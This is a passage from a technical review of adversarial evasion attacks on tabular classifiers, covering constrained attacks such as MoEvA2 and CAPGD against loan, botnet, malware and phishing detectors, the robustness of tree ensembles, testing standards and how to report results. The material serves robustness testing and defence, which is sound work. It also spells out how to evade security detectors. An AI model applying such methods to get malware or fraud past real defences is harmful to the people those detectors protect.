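A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a payment of 332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to 9,900, the payment must fall to 328.82. A record that keeps the old payment is very close to the original, but its fields are inconsistent. Because an equation ties the payment to the other fields, valid loans form a thin surface in the space of all records, and a random step almost always leaves that surface.

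Norms can also exaggerate a change. Switching a record from TCP to UDP alters only one property, but it changes two columns by 1 each, which gives an l2 distance of 1.41.

What an attacker can change depends on the application and sometimes on whether the change raises or lowers a value. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, note that a botnet's operator can slightly increase the duration, bytes and packets of its connections without disrupting the malware. Simonetto and colleagues' rules for botnet traffic do not let the attacker reduce the number of connections.

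### The 2016 search on PDF malware

One way to keep adversarial examples valid is to change the object itself and test whether it still works. Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans did this in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) using genetic programming, which evolves structured objects instead of lists of numbers. Guided by the classifier's score, their search altered malicious PDF files and automatically checked whether each variant was still malicious. For all 500 malicious files in the study, it found variants that evaded PDFrate, a random forest, and variants that evaded Hidost, a support vector machine.

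Such a search has to rebuild and test a real file for every candidate. Simonetto and colleagues avoid this by working on the features and checking them against constraint formulas. These formulas may be incomplete, and *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, warns that incomplete constraints can let invalid examples through. Of the 53 studies it covers, 33 considered which features an attacker can change.

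### How MoEvA2 balances three goals

MoEvA2 needs the model's predicted probability for each candidate, a list of changeable features and a list of constraints. It minimises three quantities:

1. the probability of the class the attacker wants to avoid, such as "botnet" or "reject this loan"
2. the distance from the original record
3. the total penalty for broken constraints

The penalty for a constraint is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For the rule a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b), and for the equation a = b it is |a − b|. The loan of 9,900 with the old payment therefore has a penalty of 3.32, before any scaling. For two rules combined, the penalty is the sum of their penalties if both must hold and the smaller of the two if either one is enough.

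The search starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule. In each generation, it creates children that take some feature values from one parent and the rest from another. It then randomly changes some of the features the attacker controls, keeping each within its bounds, and selects the candidates with the best trade-offs.

Selection depends on dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three goals and better on at least one. For example, candidate A has a rejection probability of 0.45 and a distance of 0.15, while B has a probability of 0.60 and a distance of 0.10. If both obey all the rules, neither dominates the other, and the search can keep both. B dominates a third candidate that has a probability of 0.60 and a distance of 0.12 and breaks a rule. This method needs no weights to combine the goals into one score. The attack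 succeeds if it finds a misclassified record within the distance limit that has no penalties.

MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, not an evolution strategy. Unlike CMA-ES, it does not sample around a weighted average of the best candidates or learn a covariance matrix. This can be an advantage under constraints, because the average of two valid records may be invalid. There is no protocol halfway between TCP and UDP, and the average of two valid loans usually violates the payment formula. Recombination can also violate the formula if a child gets its loan amount from one parent and its payment from the other, but that child then incurs a penalty.

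### Neural networks: almost every record fooled

Simonetto and colleagues tested a neural network and a random forest on two datasets, and only a random forest on two others.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Immutable features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | accept or reject a loan | 47 | 19 | 10 |
| CTU-13 | detect botnet traffic | 756 | 324 | 360 |
| Malware | detect malicious Windows programs | 24,222 | 88 | 7 |
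| URL | detect phishing addresses | 63 | not reported | 14 |

They scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and limited the l2 distance to 4 on CTU-13 and 0.2 on the other datasets. MoEvA2 ran for 1,000 generations on CTU-13 and 100 on the others. The next table shows how often each attack fooled the neural networks, first counting all records and then only valid ones.

| Attack | Loans, all | Loans, valid | Botnet, all | Botnet, valid |
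|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with constraint penalties | 22.0% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

PGD, the standard gradient attack, fooled the botnet network every time, but none of the records it produced were valid. To repair them, the solver searched for a valid record near each one, but it either found none within the limit or found one that the network classified correctly.

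Adding the penalties to PGD's loss worked on some loan records but on no botnet traffic. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet failure to the 360 constraints, whose gradients can point in conflicting directions.

Constraints explain only part of the gap. Even when invalid loans counted as successes, PGD fooled an undefended network on 22% of records, compared with 99.9% for MoEvA2. PGD must therefore have missed many adversarial examples for other reasons, such as an unsuitable step size.

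### Random forests: from 5% to 42%

MoEvA2 was much less successful on the forests. The comparison was a white-box heuristic for trees that ignores constraints.

| Dataset | MoEvA2: valid record found | MoEvA2: wrong class found | MoEvA2: both in one record | Heuristic: both in one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 99.98% | 61.8% | 41.5% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | 100% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Malware | 100% | 100% | 39.3% | 0% |
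| URL | 100% | 32.1% | 31.9% | 8.5% |

For every original in the malware data, MoEvA2 could find a valid record and a record that the forest misclassified, but it found a record that was both for only 39.3% of the originals. On CTU-13, it easily found valid records but rarely found misclassified ones. The same search had fooled the neural network on every CTU-13 record under the same constraints and distance limit, so the constraints alone cannot explain the 5.4% success rate against the forest.

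The botnet forest may rely on features that the attacker cannot change, in which case few valid adversarial examples exist. MoEvA2 may also have missed some. On a forest, a candidate that has not crossed a threshold has the same probability as the original but a greater distance, so the original dominates it. The search therefore tends to discard partial progress toward a change that works only when several features cross their thresholds together. An exact attack could at least partly distinguish these explanations, because Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program can include linear constraints, and 326 of the 360 constraints are linear.

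Retraining the forests on examples generated by MoEvA2 cut the attack's success rate from 41.5% to 3.9% on loans, but only from 39.3% to 37.7% on malware. Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding artificial constraints. They created new features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and required the attacker to keep the new features consistent with the existing ones. This halved MoEvA2's success rate on the loan forest, to 19.7%. A better attack might undo this gain by recalculating the new features after every change.

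### Gradient attacks catch up on most datasets

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues introduced CAPGD, a gradient attack that handles constraints better. It halves its step size when progress stalls, carries some momentum from earlier steps and tries a second, random starting point. After each step, it recalculates features that depend on others, such as the loan payment. Simonetto's team tested CAPGD and MoEvA2 on five neural networks per dataset. The table gives the average robust accuracy, counting only valid adversarial examples as successes, with the average running time in brackets. WiDS is a dataset on the survival of intensive-care patients.

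| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAPGD, then MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.4% | 34.3% (3 s) | 34.8% (95 s) | 27.6% (44 s) |
| LCLD | 67.7% | 18.3% (3 s) | 18.4% (70 s) | 12.9% (37 s) |
| WiDS | 76.5% | 47.3% (3 s) | 53.8% (61 s) | 45.2% (45 s) |
| CTU | 95.9% | 95.9% (6 s) | 65.1% (113 s) | 65.1% (128 s) |

On three of the four datasets, the gradient attack did at least as well as the evolutionary search, MoEvA2, in about a twentieth of the time or less. On the botnet data, the gradient attack found no adversarial examples. MoEvA2 made one botnet network fail on every record and reduced another's robustness to 40.8%, but had little or no effect on the other three. Running it for 1,000 generations instead of 100 reduced the robustness of two partly resistant networks to zero, while two others stayed fully robust.

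The better attack varied by network, which the averages don't show. CAPGD did better on ten of the 20 networks, MoEvA2 on eight, and they tied on two. A combined attack called CAA takes advantage of this by running CAPGD first, then MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer gradient attack that adjusts the weight of each constraint as it runs. When the attack searched for a single change that would fool a model on many records, its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's. It also ran at least 45 times faster than the fastest earlier method. But both the model and the constraints must be differentiable, so the attack cannot be used directly on a tree ensemble.

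### Tree ensembles in the newer studies

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ranks more than 200 models by robust accuracy under CAA, but all of them are neural networks. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to constrained ones.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) includes a random forest and XGBoost. CAPGD cannot run on trees, so for these two models CAA is just MoEvA2. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class, such as phishing addresses, before and after the attack.

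| Dataset | Forest | XGBoost | Five neural networks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 64.6% → 27.5% | 67.9% → 10.3% | 0.0% to 52.6% |
| URL | 95.9% → 48.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 8.3% to 56.9% |
| WiDS | 49.3% → 11.0% | 80.4% → 35.7% | 5.5% to 63.6% |

Lacking a gradient did not make the trees unusually robust. Two foundation models, large networks that classify new tables from examples without retraining, fell to about 9% and 10% on the loan data.

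Djilani and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on one model against the others. On the loan data, examples made on VIME, a neural network, reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% when MoEvA2 attacked the forest directly. CAPGD, a gradient attack, could cause almost all of VIME's errors on its own. MoEvA2 therefore missed weaknesses in the forest that a gradient attack on a different model exposed. This did not happen on the URL data, where the most effective transferred examples left the forest's accuracy at 76.3%.

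*FraudBench* (2026) shows how much the treatment of constraints affects the results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues ran CAPGD on loan data without its constraints and filtered out the invalid results afterward, which left 3.7 successful examples on average. When they built the constraints and the attacker's limits into the attack, it found 2,832.3 within the same size limit. On a dataset of online payments, enforcing valid records during the attack also increased the number of successes, but freezing the features that an attacker does not control reduced it again. They could not use CAPGD on their XGBoost models, and they ran Square Attack only without constraints or with filtering afterward, so their results do not show how XGBoost would fare against a search that enforces the constraints throughout.

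In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from four features. HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain 0 or 1. With a final step that rounded values that should be whole numbers and left each record with one option per category, it changed 42.9%. ZOO changed no predictions.

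A2PM, a method designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the predictions in 0.17 seconds, while the constrained HopSkipJump took 196 seconds. But these constraints cover only one feature at a time, so a record that satisfies them may still combine values that never occur together. Silva and colleagues did not test an evolutionary attack.

Some recent work still omits constraints. The evasion test in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets every feature change and enforces no rules on feature types or relationships between features.

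### Changes that are possible but expensive

Attackers may avoid a valid change because it costs money or attracts attention. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* counts both as costs when training boosted trees to detect spam on Twitter. It sorts changes to 25 features into four levels of cost, rating increases and decreases separately. For example, posting fewer tweets costs a spammer almost nothing, while posting many more makes the account suspicious. Hosting a malicious page on more servers is among the most expensive changes.

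The training algorithm allows features that are easy to change to move further than those that are hard to change, and chooses splits that are robust to those changes. The exact integer program then finds the lowest-cost way to evade each model. The table compares one cost-aware model with an ordinary one and with three trained for a uniform l-infinity limit. The last column uses one of the paper's four measures of cost.

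| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Uniform limit, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
| Uniform limit, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.109 |
| Uniform limit, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| Cost-aware | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |

The cost-aware model in the table was more accurate than the model with the smallest uniform limit and harder to evade on all four measures. The two models with larger uniform limits were harder to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models, but they raised far more false alarms than the cost-aware model in the table. So training for a uniform norm can protect a model, but it may reduce accuracy by defending against changes that attackers would avoid anyway.

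The comparison does not isolate the effect of the costs, because the uniform models also used an older training algorithm. The researchers set the costs by their own judgement.

### Missing gradients, constraints or both?

Evolutionary search has an advantage both when a classifier lacks gradients and when records must satisfy constraints, but the evidence for each comes from different models. Neural networks have gradients, so MoEvA2's early lead on them must have come from the constraints or from weak gradient attacks. Better gradient attacks removed that lead on three of four datasets. The lead survived on the botnet data, which has 360 constraints, so a large number of constraints can favour evolutionary search even when gradients are available.

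CAPGD cannot attack tree ensembles directly because they have no gradient for it to use, which leaves gradient-free search and adversarial examples transferred from other models. None of these studies compared MoEvA2 with another gradient-free search that enforced the same constraints on the same trees, so the results do not show that the search has to be evolutionary. One candidate for such a comparison is the label-only attack described in *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which optimises changes under realistic constraints and also works on tree-based models.

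## Should a gradient-free attack be a standard part of robustness testing?

Gradient-free attacks have exposed weaknesses in tree ensembles and in neural networks with misleading gradients, so it seems reasonable to require at least one in every robustness test. The case for this rule is strong when the tester can only query the model, but weaker when the tester can read the trees, because faster and more accurate attacks then exist. Either way, the rule also needs to set minimum conditions for the attack, since a badly configured search can make a fragile tree ensemble look robust.

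### What existing guidance asks for

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes an early version of the rule: "Try at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack." They list it among common pitfalls, below the flaws that could invalidate a whole evaluation. Its main purpose is to detect gradient masking, so the tester also needs a gradient attack for comparison. For models that return scores, they suggest ZOO, SPSA or NES, but warn that ZOO may be ineffective when the loss is hard to optimise. They write that no item on the list is necessary or sufficient, and that following the list blindly is likely to be counterproductive.

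*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes score-based and label-based attacks such as NES, random walks, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. The taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary and does not prescribe a set of attacks. Its section on black-box attacks does not discuss tree ensembles. NIST does recommend testing defences against strong attacks adapted to them. It also warns that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared, because the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

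The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness covers only neural networks. The first part, ISO (2021), is an overview, and the second, ISO (2023), covers mathematical proofs of robustness. The third, ISO (2025), covers statistical methods and was still a draft in June 2026. Its clause on adversarial robustness names the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which both need gradients, but no gradient-free attack. Other clauses describe tests with random noise and sampling to estimate the probability of rare failures. A tester could in principle apply these methods to trees.

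The EU AI Act applies to tree ensembles as well as neural networks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", but the article does not specify any attack or test.

Technical standards will supply more detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The two most relevant standards are unfinished. CEN's *prEN 18282*, a European draft on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026. Its scope includes adversarial examples, according to the summary on StandICT.eu, a website about technology standards. The robustness standard, part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the German standards body DIN, is at an earlier stage. Its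 project page gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and shows no draft.

The 2019 checklist is the only one of the published documents that recommends a gradient-free attack, and it is voluntary. A bank or security company that uses boosted trees therefore has little official guidance on how to test them.

### The case for a standard attack

A gradient-free attack runs on any model that returns an output, so a tester can use the same code on a forest, a neural network or a complete system that contains several models. Testing the complete system is useful because a deployed tree classifier usually includes more than its trees. It may also rescale features, fill in missing values and apply hand-written rules to the final score. An attack that queries the whole system covers these steps, which an analysis of the trees alone would miss.

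Gradient-free attacks also catch false robustness, which is why AutoAttack includes one. A gradient attack gives no information about a tree ensemble's robustness, so a gradient-free attack is the obvious choice when the tester can't inspect the trees. But a standard that allowed any gradient-free attack would allow ZOO, which overstates XGBoost's robustness.

The third argument is about time and money. Suppose a company tests 1,000 inputs with 1,000 queries each. The table uses the speed of LM-MA-ES in the 2017 attack, about 0.74 seconds for 1,000 queries. It also includes three checks on 100 of the inputs. The last column uses the price Ilyas and colleagues gave, $2.40 per thousand queries.

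| Run | Queries | Time on a laptop | Price through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sampling spreads, 100 inputs | 400,000 | 5 minutes | $960 |
| Main run with the best spread, 1,000 inputs | 1,000,000 | 12 minutes | $2,400 |
| Four more random seeds, 100 inputs | 400,000 | 5 minutes | $960 |
| Twice as many queries per input, 100 inputs | 200,000 | 2.5 minutes | $480 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | about 25 minutes | $4,800 |

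For a company that runs its own model, the test takes less than half an hour of computing time. The measured robust accuracy would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Setting up the attack and specifying the data constraints would probably take far longer than running it.

### Better attacks exist when the trees are readable

Developers can normally inspect their own tree models, and when they can, a black-box attack is a poor first choice. The leaf-tuple attack beat Cube on boosted trees for handwritten digits, and at the speed measured in that test, it could attack all 1,000 inputs in four minutes.

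Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, except perhaps a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as an encryption key. By that standard, a developer should not assume that real attackers cannot see the trees. A trained ensemble is not such a secret, because an attacker who obtains a copy can keep using it until the developer trains a substantially different model.

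The objection is right about the trees themselves, but gradient-free search still complements the exact methods. The exact program does not cover the software around the trees unless someone translates that software into equations. Its linear constraints cannot express rules such as the loan payment formula, and it can be very slow on large models. A gradient-free attack can query the complete system, check any rule that a computer can evaluate, and stop after a fixed number of queries.

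### A failed attack can look like a guarantee

If an attack finds no failures, a reader may conclude that none exist. A standard could build this mistake into its criterion for passing. ISO describes a method in its draft in which developers set a threshold before the test and consider the system robust if its performance drops by less than that. It gives adversarial testing as one example. Unless the standard also specifies how strong the attack must be, developers can pass more easily by using a weak one. ISO acknowledges elsewhere in the draft that sampling methods are "not sound", meaning that they cannot guarantee the absence of failures.

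A tester can partly prevent this problem by reporting that robust accuracy is "at most 40%" and that the attack found no adversarial example for that 40% of inputs in 1,000 queries each. If the tester can read the trees, verification can add a lower bound.

A test can be worthwhile even if it doesn't guarantee robustness. NIST argues that adversarial testing before deployment can close off many routes of attack and may make attacks too difficult for some attackers. This benefit depends on fixing the weaknesses the test finds, and a favourable score against a weak attack provides no protection.

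### The settings can decide the result

According to Carlini and colleagues, different settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude. They suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. If it does not, the original number was probably enough.

This check can mislead on tree ensembles, because extra iterations do not help a search whose samples are too close together to cross a threshold. In the phishing tests by Rajhans and Khawarey, ZOO would have passed the check against XGBoost, although Square Attack easily fooled the same kind of model.

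A more direct check is to count how many candidates in the first round have a different score from the original input. If nearly all the scores are identical, the tester should widen the spread before using the remaining queries. The check takes only a few dozen queries per input. However, a changed score shows only that the samples crossed a threshold, not that the search is effective.

A tester can legitimately try several attack settings and keep the smallest successful change for each input, because an adversarial example is a real failure of the model whichever setting found it. In most machine learning experiments, by contrast, choosing settings after seeing the test results makes a method look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining the results of different attacks for each input, because averaging each attack's results separately hides the fact that the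 attacks may succeed on different inputs.

The greater risk is that a tester who wants a good score will run only one weak setting. Publishing the settings helps, but a reader may not know which values are reasonable for a given model. The strongest safeguard is to run the same attack on a tree ensemble whose exact distances are known. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend trying any new attack on deliberately vulnerable models first.

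Some gradient-free attacks don't need a step size. Croce and colleagues designed their attack on neural networks to avoid a careful choice of step size, and the leaf-tuple attack jumps directly between boxes. But both need access to the model's internals.

### Small changes may not be realistic ones

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based limits do not match real threats well, but argue that the tests are still useful because a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This argument is weaker for tables whose features must obey rules. MoEvA2's results on the malware data showed that a search can find a misclassified record for every original but often fail to find one that is also valid.

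Real attackers may also use much cruder methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A test that allows only tiny changes to each pixel would not cover these methods.

However, a gradient-free attack doesn't need a norm limit. The search can reject or penalise invalid records, even when the rules have no gradient. It can also vary the amount of cropping or blurring instead of individual pixels. The appropriate constraints depend on the application. Rajhans and Khawarey point out that someone who builds a phishing page controls most of its features, but some features of network traffic determine others. An unconstrained test is therefore more informative for their phishing models than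 for their traffic models.

A norm-limited test is also useful when there is no attacker, because it measures how sensitive a classifier is, in the worst case, to small errors in its inputs. The tester should label that result as a measure of sensitivity and report attacks with realistic constraints separately.

### What the toolkits offer

Carlini and colleagues named CleverHans and Foolbox as useful software for robustness tests, but both mainly serve neural networks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has better support for trees. It works with models from scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and can attack them with ZOO and HopSkipJump. It also includes the merging method of Hongge Chen and others, which gives lower bounds on the robustness of tree ensembles, and an attack on single decision trees.

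A company that installs only the toolbox and keeps its default settings would still miss the strongest tests for tree ensembles. ZOO's default difference step is too small for many of these models. The toolbox's Square Attack is designed for images, so tabular data needs an adapted version that changes random sets of columns. The leaf-tuple attack, Veritas and MoEvA2 are distributed as separate research code.

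### A testing sequence for each level of access

The best order of tests depends on the tester's access, which is often greater than an attacker's.

If the trees are readable, the tester can proceed in three steps:

1. Run the leaf-tuple attack on every input to get an upper bound on each minimum distance.
2. Compute exact distances for a sample and lower bounds for the other inputs.
3. Run a gradient-free attack on the complete system, with the constraints that a real attacker would face.

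The third step also checks the first two. No attack on the trees can succeed with a smaller change than the exact minimum. If a black-box attack on the whole system seems to succeed with a smaller one, the cause may be a rounding error, a mistake in the exact calculation or a weakness in the surrounding software.

If the model returns only scores, the tester should first check the sampling spread, then query random points within the limit as a baseline to show how much a search contributes. The tester should then run a score-based random search, which Rajhans and Khawarey recommend as the main test for tree ensembles. They suggest HopSkipJump as a complement. Running both also helps when one attack does badly, as Cube did on the breast-cancer data. An evolution strategy with several initial spreads would be a useful but less tested third attack.

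The tester can also train a stand-in tree ensemble on similar data. Because the tester has access to the stand-in's trees, exact methods can produce adversarial examples to try on the real model. The tester can also run the black-box attacks on the stand-in and measure how much larger their perturbations are than the smallest that would change its prediction. This gap is only a rough guide to the real model, because it can depend heavily on how the trees were trained.

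If the model returns only labels, the attack can start from real records that the model already places in the wrong class. This helps when the features must obey rules, because real records already obey them. Several starts are important because results vary so much between runs. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier research.

Running ten starts of 1,000 queries each on 1,000 inputs would take 10 million queries and cost $24,000 at the price above. Testing 100 inputs instead would reduce the cost to $2,400 but increase the standard error to as much as 5 percentage points.

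Published figures for how many queries an attack needs differ widely. NIST writes that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, while Carlini and colleagues considered more than 100,000 unremarkable. The attacks' goals may explain part of the difference, because finding any adversarial example within a generous perturbation limit takes fewer queries than finding the one closest to the original input. A thousand queries may be enough to show that a model is vulnerable but not to measure the minimum distance accurately.

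Many other models, including language models, are available only through an interface, and the same kind of search can test them. The tester must first define which changes are allowed and what counts as a wrong answer.

### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the attack and judge how strong it was. For this, a report needs at least:

- the accuracy without an attack and at several sizes of change, with the norm and the scaling of the features
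- the number of queries per input, counting failed attacks at their full budget
- the step size or sampling spread, and the other values tried
- the number of starting points and random seeds, and how much the results varied
- the features that the attack could change, the rules it had to obey, and whether it enforced them during the search or afterward
- a comparison with exact results on a sample, or the reason there is none

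The exact comparison takes less work if the aim is to estimate robust accuracy at one fixed limit. Suppose an attack leaves the model correct on 400 of 1,000 inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. The other 600 need no further testing because the model fails on them. The tester picks 100 of the 400 at random and runs the exact program, which finds adversarial examples within the limit for 38. About 62% of the 400 are therefore robust, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 25%, about 15 percentage points lower than the attack alone indicated.

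At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, computing exact distances for 100 inputs would take about 10 hours for their standard boosted trees and 33 hours for the robustly trained version. Checking only whether an adversarial example exists within the limit may be faster. If that is still too slow, the tester can use a smaller sample and report the greater uncertainty.

### Testing the learning algorithm

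An evolutionary search can also look for faults in the way an algorithm learns. Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, evolved formulas and generated a dataset of 200 points from each. They trained XGBoost and a support vector machine to predict the formula's value, and the search favoured formulas that the support vector machine learned well and XGBoost learned badly. For one of these, −0.000135 cos(x), XGBoost predicted the same value everywhere, while the support vector machine learned the curve well. A fixed threshold in XGBoost's code makes it reject any split that improves the training loss by 0.000001 or less, even if the user sets the minimum improvement to zero. The curve varies so little that the squared deviations from its mean add up to only about 0.00000006 over the 160 training points, so no split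 could improve the loss enough. When the researchers rescaled the target values, XGBoost learned the curve almost perfectly. They found no mention of this behaviour in the documentation, although a user had noticed it in an online discussion that closed in 2018. They reported the fault, and a correction was under way in November 2026. Each search took 61 hours, far longer than the attack in the cost example, but the fault it found can affect any XGBoost model trained to predict very small numbers. A search for adversarial examples would be unlikely to find this fault, because the faulty model's prediction never changes.
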